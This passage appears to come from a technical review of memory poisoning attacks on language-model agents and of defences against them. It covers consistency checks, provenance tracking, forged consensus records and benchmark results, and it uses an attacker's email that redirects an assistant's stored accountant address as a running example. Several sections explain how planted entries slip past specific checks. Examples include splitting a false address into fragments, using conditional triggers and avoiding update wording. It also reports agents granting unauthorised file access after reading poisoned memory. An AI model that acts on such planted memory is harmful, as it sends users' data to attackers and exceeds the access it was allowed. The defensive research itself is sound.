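*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, the January 2026 study in which a model gave malicious entries its top score, expressed such judgments as numbers. The study's agent answers questions about patient records by writing database code. All staff share its memory, which stores earlier questions and solutions as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who claims in queries that one patient's data have moved to another patient's number. The agent then answers later questions about the first patient with the second patient's data. The accountant's email similarly redirects the assistant from a correct identifier to a wrong one.

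Before saving an entry, the software gives it a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model checks whether the generated code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer matches the correct one in the dataset. The software also scans for dangerous code and for typical redirections, such as "do not use patient X anymore". It saves only entries with a high score and no critical failure.

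The team ran 101 attack queries against the defence with two different models, each acting as both agent and guard:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Entries saved | 0 | 82 |
| Scores of saved entries | – | 1.0 |
| Scores of rejected entries | 0–0.4 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Malicious entries among those saved | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, no entries entered memory, whether harmful or harmless. The team concludes that such defences need a carefully calibrated trust threshold that neither blocks everything nor misses subtle attacks. Their results don't support this, because the two runs used different models but the same threshold. In the Gemini run, every score was either 1.0 or at most 0.40, so any threshold between those values would have admitted the same 82 entries. A higher threshold would have rejected everything, and a lower one could only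 have admitted more.

Even a rejection may have been weak evidence that an entry was malicious. If the 151 candidates included one from each of the 101 attack queries, the other 50 were harmless. In that case, the defence rejected 47 of the 101 malicious entries (47%) and 22 of the 50 harmless ones (44%), so a rejection was only about 1.06 times as likely for a malicious entry as for a harmless one. Both models are old, and a newer one might well recognise a crude redirection of patient numbers. But a model that judged text better still could not determine whether the accountant had moved.

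In a personal store, the score would also be a problem because it depends partly on comparing the agent's answer with a known correct one, and nobody has a list of correct answers about a user's private life. The search for redirections doesn't need one and might catch the email about the accountant, at least if it told the user to stop using the old address. But it would catch the genuine notice just as easily, since accountants who change address also tell clients to stop using the old one.

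The other feature is that trust decays with age. When the software fetches entries, it lowers the trust scores of older ones, drops those below a threshold, and ranks the rest by a combination of trust and similarity to the question. The team reasons that old information is more likely to be out of date, and expects planted entries to lose influence over time. But in store C, the three true records are older than the attacker's email. If all four entries started with the same score, the false address would have the highest trust when the user asked for it, and after enough time it could be the only one left above the threshold. A passport number that the user mentioned once, two years ago, would lose trust in the same way.

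## Contradiction with entries already stored

A contradiction check needs less material than a vote because a new entry can conflict with a single earlier record. If the check runs before an entry is saved, it can also keep a false address out of the store. Many memory systems already compare each new fact with related entries when they save it, but they do this to keep the store current. They usually treat a conflict as a reason to change the old entry rather than as a sign that the new one may be false.

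### How memory systems resolve a conflict

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a procedure with two phases. In the extraction phase, a language model reads the latest pair of messages, a summary of the conversation and some earlier messages, and writes out the facts worth keeping. In the update phase, the software fetches the ten stored entries most similar to each fact, and the model chooses one of four operations:

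- ADD saves the fact as a new entry if no stored entry is equivalent.
- UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing entry.
- DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

The model makes this choice from the fact and the ten entries, so it has no separate record of who supplied the fact. *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces a Mem0 prompt with the same four options. The prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026) is nearly identical but allows a deletion only if the new fact proves the old entry false, not just outdated. An attacker could meet that condition by writing that the address on file was never correct.

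In store B, the model would find the user's own statement of the accountant's address among the similar entries and could delete it as contradicted. Once the software saved the attacker's address, the only record of the address would be false, as in store A, and a later vote would have no true record to count. In store C, a single email could remove one, two or all three of the true records, depending on how many the model classifies as contradicted.

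*MoM* (2026) criticises this kind of overwriting because a wrong update cannot be undone. Its own system can record a new value as an open alternative to the old one, and can restore the old value if the new one is wrong. Several other systems also keep the history. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) keeps the previous version after an update and marks deleted entries instead of removing them. *Mem++* (2026) never deletes a record, though an optional step can mark older versions as superseded. The graph version of Mem0 keeps contradicted relations and marks them as invalid. By contrast, the update tool in *Uni-Mem* (2026) replaces an entry's text and embedding and keeps only its identifier. In *MemGuard* (2026), the model is prompted to add rather than update when in doubt, to avoid overwriting valid history.

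The table applies the possible rules to store B, which holds one true record of the address.

| Rule for a conflict | After the attacker's email | After a genuine notice |
|---|---|---|
| Replace or delete the old entry | Only the false address | Only the new address |
| Mark the old entry as superseded | False address in use, true one in the history | New address in use, old one in the history |
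| Keep both entries active | Both addresses | Both addresses |
| Record an open conflict | Both addresses, marked as disputed | Both addresses, marked as disputed |
| Reject the new entry | Only the true address | Only the outdated address |

Each rule treats the two emails alike. Keeping a history makes it possible to repair the store after somebody notices the attack, but the assistant uses the false address until then, and the user cannot get back tax papers the assistant has already sent. Keeping both entries active preserves the true record for a check at retrieval time, but a vote between them would tie.

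Some rules also depend on whose memory would change. *AIM* (2026), which covers systems with several users, requires an update to contradict or build on an existing entry of the user who supplied the new information. This stops one user from changing another's memory. It would not stop an attacker who emails the victim's own assistant if the software treats everything that assistant reads as information from its user.

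### A test with 1,227 attacks

Rejecting the new entry is the only rule in the table that keeps the false address out of the store. *MemPoison*, the benchmark that includes the three-message attack described earlier, tested a check that does this. Each case consists of some clean background entries, one or more messages from an attacker, and a later request with two known outcomes, the correct one and the one the attacker wants. The cases fall into three levels:

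- Level 1 (353 cases) plants one entry that states the harmful content directly, for example that a company's production service has moved to a web address owned by the attacker.
- Level 2 (253 cases) plants several entries that look harmless one by one and mislead the assistant only when it reads them together.
- Level 3 (621 cases) plants an entry that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

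The team generated 12,760 variants of 100 scenarios in office work, programming and similar settings. Automatic filters and human reviewers reduced these to 1,227. The reviewers rejected many level 1 cases because the false content was too obvious, so those that remain should be harder to catch than a typical crude attack. The attacker's text arrived through the user's input, a tool's output or another agent.

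The experiments covered ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and three memory designs. One stores each text whole, another splits it into single facts, and the third keeps the text along with notes and a summary. The software fetched three entries for each request, and the team repeated every run five times.

The corruption rate is the share of attacked requests for which the model's answer matched the attacker's goal. A program scored the answers by comparing words. Two people checked 800 of its judgments, and it agreed with them on 98% of the answers they considered clearly correct or clearly corrupted. But it also counted as corrupted 63 answers that both people had called ambiguous, so the published rates may be somewhat too high.

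| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All attacks | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Novelty filter | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% | 94.0% |
| Language-model judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Source weighting | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
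| First two filters plus source weighting | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

The consistency check rejects entries that conflict with the store, while the novelty filter rejects entries that are unlike anything in it. The judge, a small model (Qwen3-8B), receives the new entry, a label for its source and a shortened summary of the store. During retrieval, source weighting lowers the rank of entries from less trusted sources.

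At level 1, the attacker plants just one entry, and the check reduces the corruption rate by about nine tenths. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that consistency checks fail on single planted entries. The result also holds when every family of similar cases has equal weight, so that near-duplicates don't count several times. The rate then falls from 51.0% to 4.0% (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

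The remaining 4.8% may be close to the lowest rate this experiment can measure. When the team tested a rule that rejects every update, the corruption rate was still 3.7%. No attacker's text was in the store in those runs, so the 3.7% presumably reflects scoring errors and models that reached the attacker's answer by chance. That rate covers the whole benchmark rather than level 1 alone, but it suggests that the consistency check stopped nearly all the level 1 attacks that any write-time check could stop.

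### What the consistency check compares

The check compares a new entry $x$ with each trusted entry $m$ in the store and calculates a risk score:

$$r(x,m)=\min\bigl(1,\;0.45\,a(x,m)+0.35\,s(x,m)+0.20\,u(x)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ measures how many words the two entries share, $s$ indicates whether they contain different domains, email addresses or similar items, and $u$ indicates whether the new entry uses words such as "update", "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the new entry if its highest score against any trusted entry exceeds 0.58.

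If $s$ and $u$ are each either 0 or 1, the word overlap that leads to a rejection follows from the weights:

| The two entries contain different addresses | The new entry uses update wording | Word overlap needed for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | More than 7% |
| Yes | No | More than 51% |
| No | Yes | More than 84% |
| No | No | Rejection is impossible |

The check therefore mainly detects changed addresses, which suits attacks that move a service to the attacker's server. It would be much weaker against other false facts. The false playlist count from Karunanidhi's tests contains no address and no update wording, so unless the check treats plain numbers like addresses, the score cannot exceed 0.45 and the check would accept the entry, even though the store holds the correct number.

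The check also needs something to compare the new entry with, which the appendix to *MemPoison* calls "an existing reference state". The software therefore saves each case's clean background entries without checking them. Two details indicate that these entries nearly always contain the true fact. The models rarely completed the clean tasks when the software fetched no entries, but accuracy became high and stable once it fetched at least one, so the answers must have come from the store. In a separate test of honest updates, the team had to remove the necessary information from the background before supplying it as an update.

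Level 1 therefore corresponds to store B, or perhaps store C, and the result does not apply to store A. Store A has no record of the accountant's address, so the check can only compare the attacker's email with entries on other matters. Compared with a note about a peanut allergy, for example, the email would score little more than the 0.20 for update wording, so the software would save the false address. An undefended assistant would probably also do worse than the 45.4% in the table, because no true record would compete with the planted one.

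The check might still reject the false address in store A, but only because it differs from someone else's. Suppose the store contains the dentist's email address. The accountant's new address differs from it, and if the email uses the word "updated", an overlap of just 7% is enough for a rejection. Unless the check also confirms that both addresses belong to the same person, it would reject many genuine new contacts too.

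If the software saves the attacker's address in store A and treats saved entries as trusted, later checks will use the false address as their reference. When the accountant later writes from his real address to announce a change, or the user tries to correct the record, the check would probably reject the correct information. A rule that favours the older entry would keep whichever address arrived first, even if it is false.

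The novelty filter doesn't depend on a conflict, so it could help with store A, but it could also reject genuine entries. Its score combines the share of the entry's words that are not in trusted memory (weighted 0.55), the presence of new addresses (0.25) and suspicious external markers (0.20), and it rejects entries that score above 0.68. An entry with a new address and no suspicious markers would be rejected if more than about 78% of its words were new, and a genuine first mention of a contact can contain that many. The filter would also be strictest with new users, whose stores contain few words to match. At level 1 it stopped very few attacks, probably because a false version of a stored fact reuses most of that fact's words.

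### Honest changes also cause conflicts

The consistency check barely lowers accuracy in the runs without an attack, but those runs include only the background entries, which the software saves unchecked. Because they contain no later changes, the accuracy column does not show how many honest changes the check would reject.

The team measured this drawback for one rule, the one that rejects every update. Under that rule, models were 2.2% accurate when they had to use new information from a legitimate update. The paper reports no such figure for the consistency check. The team set the check's threshold on separate clean data so that about 85% of honest entries would pass. The share of honest changes that pass is probably much lower, because an honest change resembles a stored entry, gives a different value and is often worded as an update. A genuine notice from the accountant has all three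 features and would get the same score as the attacker's copy of it.

A personal assistant routinely has to remember changes of this kind. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests five abilities, including knowledge updates, which it defines as recognising changes in the user's personal information and updating what the assistant knows. Karunanidhi counts 78 questions of this type among the benchmark's 500. The histories contain no attacker, and Wu and colleagues filled them with unrelated chats chosen to conflict as little as possible. Nearly every conflict in them should therefore be a legitimate update, and an assistant that rejected conflicting entries would fail most of those 78 questions.

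Karunanidhi's own system, Aegis, answered 93.6% of them correctly when there was no attack. It stored each exchange with its date and left the model to work out which statement was current. Keeping both versions works well when all the statements are honest, but preferring the latest one would favour an impostor posing as the accountant.

Wu and colleagues also found that overwriting can damage memory without an attacker. In August 2024, they had people chat with ChatGPT over three to six sessions and then ask a question in a new session. With GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58% of 97 questions correctly from memory, compared with 92% when the same model read the whole history. They observed that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chats continued. OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT saves memories, so the figures describe an old product, but the risk applies to any system that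 replaces entries.

An assistant that identifies conflicts perfectly still has to decide whether each one is an honest change or a planted entry. Suppose 25 of 1,000 candidate entries conflict with the store. Twenty are honest changes, such as new phone numbers, new jobs and moved appointments, and five are planted. A conflicting entry then has a 20% chance of being planted, and blocking all 25 stops every attack but loses four honest changes for each attack stopped.

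If those five are the only planted entries among the 1,000, the chance that an entry is planted, before the check, is the 1 in 200 used earlier. All of the planted entries conflict with the store, but only about 2% of honest ones do, so by the odds formula a conflict multiplies the odds of planting by about 50. An honest change is still the more likely explanation, because planted entries are so rare.

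The factor also falls if attackers avoid conflicts. If only one of the five planted entries conflicted with the store, a conflicting entry would have about a 5% chance of being planted, and blocking all conflicts would reject 20 honest changes to stop that one entry. The other four planted entries would enter the store unnoticed.

The chance that a conflicting entry was planted also depends on the kind of fact it concerns. Suppose that 21 of the original 25 conflicts concern facts that often change, such as addresses and phone numbers, and that three of these are planted. The other four concern facts that should never change, such as a date of birth, and two of these are planted. The chance of planting is then 14% in the first group and 50% in the second, so an assistant could reasonably be more suspicious of a new date of birth than of a new email address. However, attackers have good reason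 to choose facts that change often, because few people find it strange when an accountant gets a new address.

When there are four honest changes for every attack, blocking is worthwhile if an attack does more than four times as much harm as losing an honest change. This is likely for tax papers, but rejecting an honest notice can also do harm. The assistant might send the papers to a mailbox that the accountant no longer reads or that somebody else now controls. This is a good reason to hold the new address and ask the user to confirm it, which would interrupt him only 25 times in 1,000 entries.

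### Fragments that conflict with nothing

An attacker can avoid a conflict even when the store holds the true address three times. Suppose he sends one email saying that the accountant's firm has a separate mailbox for tax documents, and another giving that mailbox's address. Neither email contradicts the accountant's ordinary address, because a firm can have both. When the user asks the assistant to send the tax papers, the assistant may combine the two entries and choose the attacker's mailbox. The store has no earlier record of the tax mailbox, so for this request store C is no better than store A.

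The *MemPoison* check would probably accept the second email. A note such as "Tax documents go to Y" gives a different address from the stored one but shares hardly any words with "The accountant's email address is X". The score is about 0.35, well below the threshold.

In the level 2 experiments, the checks compared each fragment with the entries saved before it, but not with fragments that arrived later. The consistency check cut corruption from 51.7% to 22.5%, a smaller reduction than at level 1. Recognising attacks may account for less of this reduction than it seems, because a level 2 attack generally needs all its fragments and losing any one defeats it. A filter that rejected 15% of all entries at random, without detecting attacks, would let through all the fragments of a three-fragment attack only 61% of the time, lowering the corruption rate from 51.7% to about 32%.

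The same arithmetic may explain why the novelty filter did much better at level 2 than at level 1. At level 2, it had several chances to reject part of each attack.

Retrieval also limits these attacks. Averaged over the write-time defences, the software saved every fragment but did not fetch them all in 38.6% of level 2 cases. When it did fetch them all, they pushed the answer towards the attacker's goal 83.6% of the time. In undefended runs, the level 2 corruption rate rose sharply as the software fetched more entries, while accuracy without an attack hardly changed once it fetched at least one. The main experiments fetched three entries, so an assistant that fetches five or ten may be easier to attack with fragments, although the extra entries would help a vote in store C.

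The size of the store has the opposite effect. The team ran the attacks on two existing memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, leaving their own extraction and update steps in place. With Mem0, they compared a search by embeddings alone with one that also matched keywords:

| Mem0, level 1 attacks | 50 stored records | 500 stored records |
|---|---|---|
| Search by embeddings | 21% | 11–12% |
| Search by embeddings and keywords | 45–53% | 30–33% |

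The ranges cover two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. A planted entry doesn't always displace the true one in Mem0, since the rates would otherwise be much higher. The results don't show whether Mem0's update step kept the true entry or the search missed the false one. The table suggests that a typical personal store, which may hold a few dozen entries, is more exposed than a large one.

### Entries that matter only in a later situation

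Level 3 attacks use a single entry whose effect depends on a condition. In the example from *MemPoison*, the entry tells the assistant to copy an outside address on the financial report at the end of each month. The instruction doesn't contradict how the assistant handles reports at other times. These attacks were the most successful without a defence, at 76.7%, and the consistency check still let 27.8% of them through.

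The team removed each planted entry from the fetched entries and ran the request again. This corrected 92% of the corrupted level 3 answers, which confirms that the planted entry had caused them. Removing the entry reduced the answer's match with the attacker's goal by 0.414 in the triggering situation and by about 0.17 in an ordinary one. An audit that tests new entries on ordinary requests could therefore underestimate their influence.

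The text of such entries contains both the condition and the action, so the team overstates the problem in calling them a structural blind spot of write-time defences. The team argues that the harm cannot be observed when the software saves the entry. The language-model judge looks for suspicious instructions and hidden changes of destination, so it can catch a rule that secretly copies reports to an outsider. It reduced the level 3 corruption rate to 19.2%, doing better than the consistency check at that level but worse at level 1.

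A contradiction check would be less useful if the attacker wrote that the accountant is on leave in January and that a colleague at another address will handle documents until he returns. Accountants send genuine notices like this. The notice is compatible with all three true records in store C, so the check gives no grounds for rejecting it. If the user sends his tax papers in January, the model could reasonably prefer the notice to the older records, because only the notice covers that month.

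## Copies and summaries that look like agreement

A vote counts each entry as independent evidence, but an assistant can write several entries from one message. The software may save both a summary and a short fact from the email about the accountant. Weeks later the user asks for the address, the assistant repeats it, and the software saves that conversation. The store now holds three entries with the attacker's address, all derived from the attacker's one email.

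Some memory designs make such copies routinely. *MemSIF* (2026) describes a system that keeps conversations as segments and event histories and also converts them into facts. According to the paper, this conversion can introduce redundancy. In the Letta run described earlier, one planted instruction ended up in both a core block and an archival entry.

### How copies change the vote in store B

If the email produces three entries in store B, the five fetched entries consist of the one true record, those three copies, and one unrelated entry.

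| What the vote counts | True address | False address | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries, with one saved from the email | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Entries, with three saved from the email | 1 | 3 | False address wins |
| Origins, with three entries saved from the email | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Under the stricter RobustRAG setting, the copies would also cause the software to remove the true address and keep the false one. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and four answers, an address needs at least 1.6 votes to be kept.

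Copies and summaries also weaken SMSR's random draws. If one email fills three of the 20 candidate places instead of one, a draw of five includes at least one of its entries 60% of the time, and the bound on the attacker's success rises from 10.4% to 68%.

The copies could help grouping, since GuardRAG might discard the three false entries as a suspicious group and keep the true one. But it would do the same to a correct new address that the assistant had saved three times.

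### Counting origins

The odds formula shows why a copy adds no evidence. For two entries $e_1$ and $e_2$ that give the same address, the likelihood ratio is:

$$\frac{P(e_1,e_2\mid \text{false})}{P(e_1,e_2\mid \text{true})}=\frac{P(e_1\mid \text{false})}{P(e_1\mid \text{true})}\times\frac{P(e_2\mid e_1,\text{false})}{P(e_2\mid e_1,\text{true})}$$

If the software derives $e_2$ from $e_1$, it does so whether or not the address is true. The last fraction is then 1, so the second entry adds no evidence. An entry from a separate source does add evidence, because an honest person who knows the accountant would rarely supply the attacker's address by chance.

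He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, call the mistake of counting copies as consensus "false corroboration". They propose recording every entry in a graph, with an arrow from each source to whatever the software derived from it. The roots of an entry are the original sources at the start of its chain, provided that the system's policy accepts them. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the root sets of two entries, the entries are independent only if

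$$R_u\neq\emptyset,\qquad R_v\neq\emptyset,\qquad R_u\cap R_v=\emptyset$$

The three false entries in store B all have the attacker's email as their root, so they count as one origin. If the software writes a weekly summary from both the email and the user's chat, the summary shares a root with each side and cannot add an independent vote to either. An entry with no accepted root does not count.

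This restores the tie in store B but doesn't resolve it, because each address then has one origin, as it would if the accountant had really moved.

The definition also depends on where the records begin. Two emails from the same attacker count as two roots, so the software would have to count senders instead, and the attacker could then use two senders. An honest user can cause a similar problem by reading a forged letter and telling the assistant the address in it. The store would record the letter and the user's statement as separate roots, although the address in both came from the forger.

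He and Yu tested their system on 24 hand-written cases. It let none of the 19 unsafe statements through as unqualified fact and passed all five supported ones. But the test program did not trace full chains of sources, so the result doesn't show how well the independence rule would work in a real store.

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) gives some evidence of how misleading repetition is for agents that turn records of their own work into lasting memory. The paper's system, GovMem, groups repeated observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, then saves the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. In a synthetic benchmark, 59.7% of the claims saved by counting repetitions should not have been saved, compared with 4.0% of those saved by GovMem.

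They also had people label 120 candidate memories from real project records:

| Rule for saving | Saved claims that were unsafe | Sent to a person | Safe claims saved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Count distinct sources | 40.0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Review every claim without independent support | 3.3% | 49.2% | 88.1% |

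Counting distinct sources barely helped, probably because different sources can still share a prompt or a tool. In a subset of 83 candidates, 7 of the 46 with independent support were unsafe to save, compared with 16 of the 22 whose support came from a copied source, a shared prompt, a shared tool or the same agent repeating itself.

The simple review rule did about as well as GovMem on safety and needed less human work. A review rule would be harder to use in personal memory, where most facts have a single origin and the user is the only available reviewer. The evidence also comes from one project's records. Reviewers examined 133 difficult candidates from outside that project and judged none safe to save automatically, though GovMem's approach had promoted 72 of them.

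A system can also apply the principle before saving an entry. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether the conversation history supports a proposed entry. The audit doesn't treat earlier entries as independent evidence for claims derived from the same history, so an assistant's restatement of the attacker's address would gain no support from the summary it came from.

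### When merging removes honest copies

Removing duplicates, which many systems already do to save space, is an imperfect defense against copies because software that merges entries by their content also merges true ones. If it reduces store C's three true records to one entry, a 3 to 1 vote against the attacker becomes a tie, as in store B.

Several systems could cause this:

- *AIM* leaves the store unchanged when an existing memory already captures the new content, so a second honest mention adds no entry.
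- *ROAM* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to write a restated stable fact once and not to invent a count. The model does keep a count for events that recur, such as buying snacks twice, but an address is a stable fact.
- *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) describes a method, MemTrim, that works after retrieval and passes each retained piece of evidence to the model only once. Store C could keep its three records, but the model might see the true address once and the false one once.

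Merging can remove the true address. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes software that clusters stored facts during idle periods and chooses one version from each cluster, normally by majority vote over the text variants. If store B's one true entry and three false ones landed in the same cluster, the software could keep only the false address, leaving no true record for later checks to count.

The same system raises its confidence in facts that the assistant has recalled and used successfully. If an email that doesn't bounce counts as a success, each message to the attacker would make his address look more reliable.

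A better design merges the text but keeps a list of all its origins. Store C would then hold one entry for the true address with three origins and one for the false address with a single origin. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) does part of this. When new evidence adds detail to a stored summary, the merged version keeps pointers to the sources of both. However, the protocol applies this rule to updates and skips a new fact that the stored summaries already imply, such as a second mention of the same address. The origin of that second mention could be lost unless the software adds the pointer separately.

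A system designed to keep support counts can still get them wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports two such bugs in a system that stores guidelines for agents. One version of the merging step rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields that omitted the support count, so the count was dropped. Another counted an entry twice whenever the model repeated that entry's number in a merge. The developers now test that total support is the same before and after each merge. That test would catch both errors, but it checks only the totals. To discount copies, the software also needs a record of which message each unit of support came from.

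### Summaries that turn remarks into facts

A summary can lose the doubt in a statement as well as its origin. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Manufactured Confidence* on Mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to rewrite conversations into facts. A control system stored every message word for word. In a casual message, the attacker said that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to admin, although her real clearance was viewer, the lowest level. An agent that controls access to files then used the stored information about Alice to handle five requests from her.

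With ten injected messages per system, Mem0 and LangMem stored the claim as a firm fact every time, and the control never did. This comparison exaggerates the difference. Kwon's measure looked for words that attribute the claim to someone, such as "said" or "user:", and the control could not fail because it put "user:" in front of each stored message. The note was also casual in tone rather than explicitly uncertain, so it contained little doubt to remove.

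Other tests in the paper give firmer support. Kwon tried four models for extracting facts in Mem0, and each removed the uncertainty from at least four of five phrasings. He also gave Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a graph of relations, explicitly uncertain or attributed claims about 12 people. Zep stored no firm fact when the claim included "probably", but it stored firm facts for 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to somebody. It also kept the original message, so one remark left two records, and a vote could count both.

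The table shows how often the agent granted access above Alice's real clearance, across 50 requests for each model and store:

| Store | No warning | Entry marked "unverified" |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 72% for all five models | 28–52% |
| LangMem | – | 20–54% |
| Word-for-word control | 72% for four models | 0–6% for four models, 72% for the other |

The 72% recurs because of the mix of requests, not because five separate measurements happened to agree. Storing the message word for word was not enough protection by itself, since only Claude Sonnet 4.6 then refused to act on it when given no warning. The scenarios were artificial, and the models are no longer current.

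Kwon also put claims about Alice directly into the agent's context, with 72 requests for each wording. A plain false statement led to unauthorised access in 81% of cases for all five models, and adding a false reference to the "system of record" did not change the rate. Adding "probably" lowered it to 0–40%, but with "reportedly" it stayed at 81% for four models. The agents therefore responded mainly to how certain the wording was. Recording an origin beside an entry may not change how the model uses it, so the software would have to count the origins itself.

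In personal memory, losing expressions of doubt may do the most damage to honest remarks. If the user says that the accountant's address is probably X but he would need to look it up, the software might save X as a fact. A vote across passages would then give the user's guess the same weight as a letter from the accountant. Kwon found that a prompt telling the model to preserve uncertainty reduced unauthorised access from 45% to 10% for uncertain claims, without making the agent hesitate over confident ones. The prompt would not help against the attacker's email, because the attacker can word it confidently.

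A separate source was more effective. When Kwon let three models check the memory against a staff directory that listed Alice's real clearance, none granted unauthorised access in 30 requests each, and none refused to decide. The directory was always right, so the test shows only that an independent source helps when it is reliable.

### False records that form a consensus

An attacker can make copies without relying on the assistant. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes FARMA, an attack that plants false records of an agent's past decisions, in which a safety check has already taken place. Later records refer to the earlier ones as established practice, so they appear to confirm each other. In the experiments, the attack planted three initial records and ran ten rounds of reinforcement.

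The attack assumes that the attacker can write to the memory store and label the records as the agent's own. Sending an email gives him much less access, but an assistant that saves its own summaries may create similar records for him.

The team ran 50 trials for each setting. The table shows how often the attack made the agent skip the check or comparison it should have carried out:

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
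|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records (three models) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

A-MemGuard, which discards entries whose reasoning departs from the majority, failed completely on patient records, and its small improvements on the other two tasks could be due to chance. The team attributes this to reinforcement, which makes the false records the consensus. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement. The comparison runs started with an empty store, and the paper describes no honest records added before the attack. If there were none, A-MemGuard had no honest majority to compare entries against, and the attack might have worked just as well with fewer false records.

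The attack succeeded about half as often on question answering and shopping. The team attributes this to information outside memory, since the question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages when it decided and the shopping agent could see three product listings. The patient-record agent had no competing evidence, and neither would an assistant looking up the accountant's address.

Of the five layers in SENTINEL, the team's own defence, only the Reasoning Guard stopped the attack in this test. It looks for signs of a forged record, such as typical phrases, implausible claims of perfect consistency and a claimed number of past runs that the store does not support. The attack succeeded on patient records 100% of the time without this layer and 0% of the time with this layer alone. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless records.

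However, the guard's list of suspicious phrases came from FARMA's own templates, and the guard gave no significant protection against a reworded version of the attack. It also examines only entries that look like records of reasoning, so it would not apply to an entry such as "The accountant's email address is Y."

### Three false records beside one genuine one

*MemForm* tested a smaller set of false evidence. In its evidence-poisoning cases, an agent learns how to handle a task from four records of past experience. In the clean version all four are genuine, and in the poisoned version three are fabricated. The agent gets no sign of which records are fabricated. Store B reaches the same 3 to 1 ratio when one email produces three entries.

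The attack success rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly both without memory and with the clean memory. The benchmark tested six models and two kinds of memory:

| Memory design | Answer format | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The model condenses the records into one reusable rule | Multiple choice | 19.1–78.5% |
| The model condenses the records into one reusable rule | Free text | 25.2–82.9% |
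| The software stores each record separately and fetches two | Multiple choice | 50.2% (110 of 219 questions) |

The first design gave nearly the same results in two software frameworks. Claude Sonnet 5 was the least affected model, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most affected. In the second design, the search retrieved at least one fabricated record in every case, and fabricated records filled 83.5% of the retrieval slots. False evidence therefore works whether the software condenses the records or keeps them separate.

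The benchmark tests decision rules, such as when to merge two customer-support tickets, rather than personal facts. Because the models could already choose the right action without memory, they had some basis for resisting the false records. They would have no such basis with a private email address, so the rates could be higher there.

A consensus check did little against these cases. An adapted A-MemGuard lowered the success rate from 66.2% to 63.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but raised it from 19.1% to 30.7% with Claude. With DeepSeek, it flagged 26.8% of the records in clean histories and 16.2% in poisoned ones. A flag was therefore weak evidence that a history was clean, probably because genuine experiences vary, while three records written for one purpose agree.

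### How few entries an attacker needs

If the search fetches every entry about the address, an attacker can win a simple vote by planting one more entry than there are honest ones. The number of emails this takes depends on how many entries the software saves from each email and what it counts as a vote.

| Store | Honest records | False entries needed | Emails needed if each yields three entries | Emails needed if the vote counts each email once |
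|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Even in a large document collection, a single planted passage usually succeeds when there is no defence, as the TrustRAG tests showed. An attacker needs more when the defence counts votes. If a search on a public subject returns ten passages and all the honest ones give the right answer, the attacker needs six of the ten places to win.

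Counting each email once makes an attack harder in stores B and C, but only if the software reliably records where each entry came from. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites work by Louck in which an attacker disguised an untrusted origin through the agent's own summaries, a trusted tool's output or invented corroboration. Store C also loses its advantage if the software merges its three true records into one but keeps the email's summary, extracted fact and restatement as separate entries, because a single email is then enough there too.

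## Checking an entry against evidence outside the store

Store A holds only one entry about the accountant's address, and it came from the attacker's email, so any evidence for checking the address has to come from outside the store. That evidence could be how the text reached the store, what the user knows, or a record someone else keeps. It helps if it tends to differ between a false address and a genuine new one, or if it limits the harm when nobody can tell them apart.

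### Recording the channel an entry came from

A signature such as SMSR's shows that the assistant's server saved an entry, but not who supplied its content. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) describes TMA-NM, a system that records the channel through which each text arrived. A monitor separate from the language model assigns each text one of four origins: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself, or an untrusted external source. The monitor ignores what the text claims about itself, so an email containing the words "bank-confirmed" is still untrusted.

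An entry's origin determines how the assistant can use it. An entry from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending out data. The assistant's own notes can only inform its answers. An untrusted entry can't support a consequential action, but the assistant may mention it along with its source.

Louck calls disguising an untrusted origin "laundering". The paper covers the three channels mentioned earlier: the agent's own summaries, a trusted tool's output and invented corroboration.

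In TMA-NM, anything derived from untrusted text is also untrusted. The summary, the extracted fact and the later restatement of the accountant's email would all keep the email's untrusted label. A tool's output is untrusted if any of its inputs is, and untrusted entries cannot confirm each other.

An action that relies on an untrusted value can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that particular action. The approval works once and applies only to that tool, value and amount, so an attacker cannot reuse it for another address.

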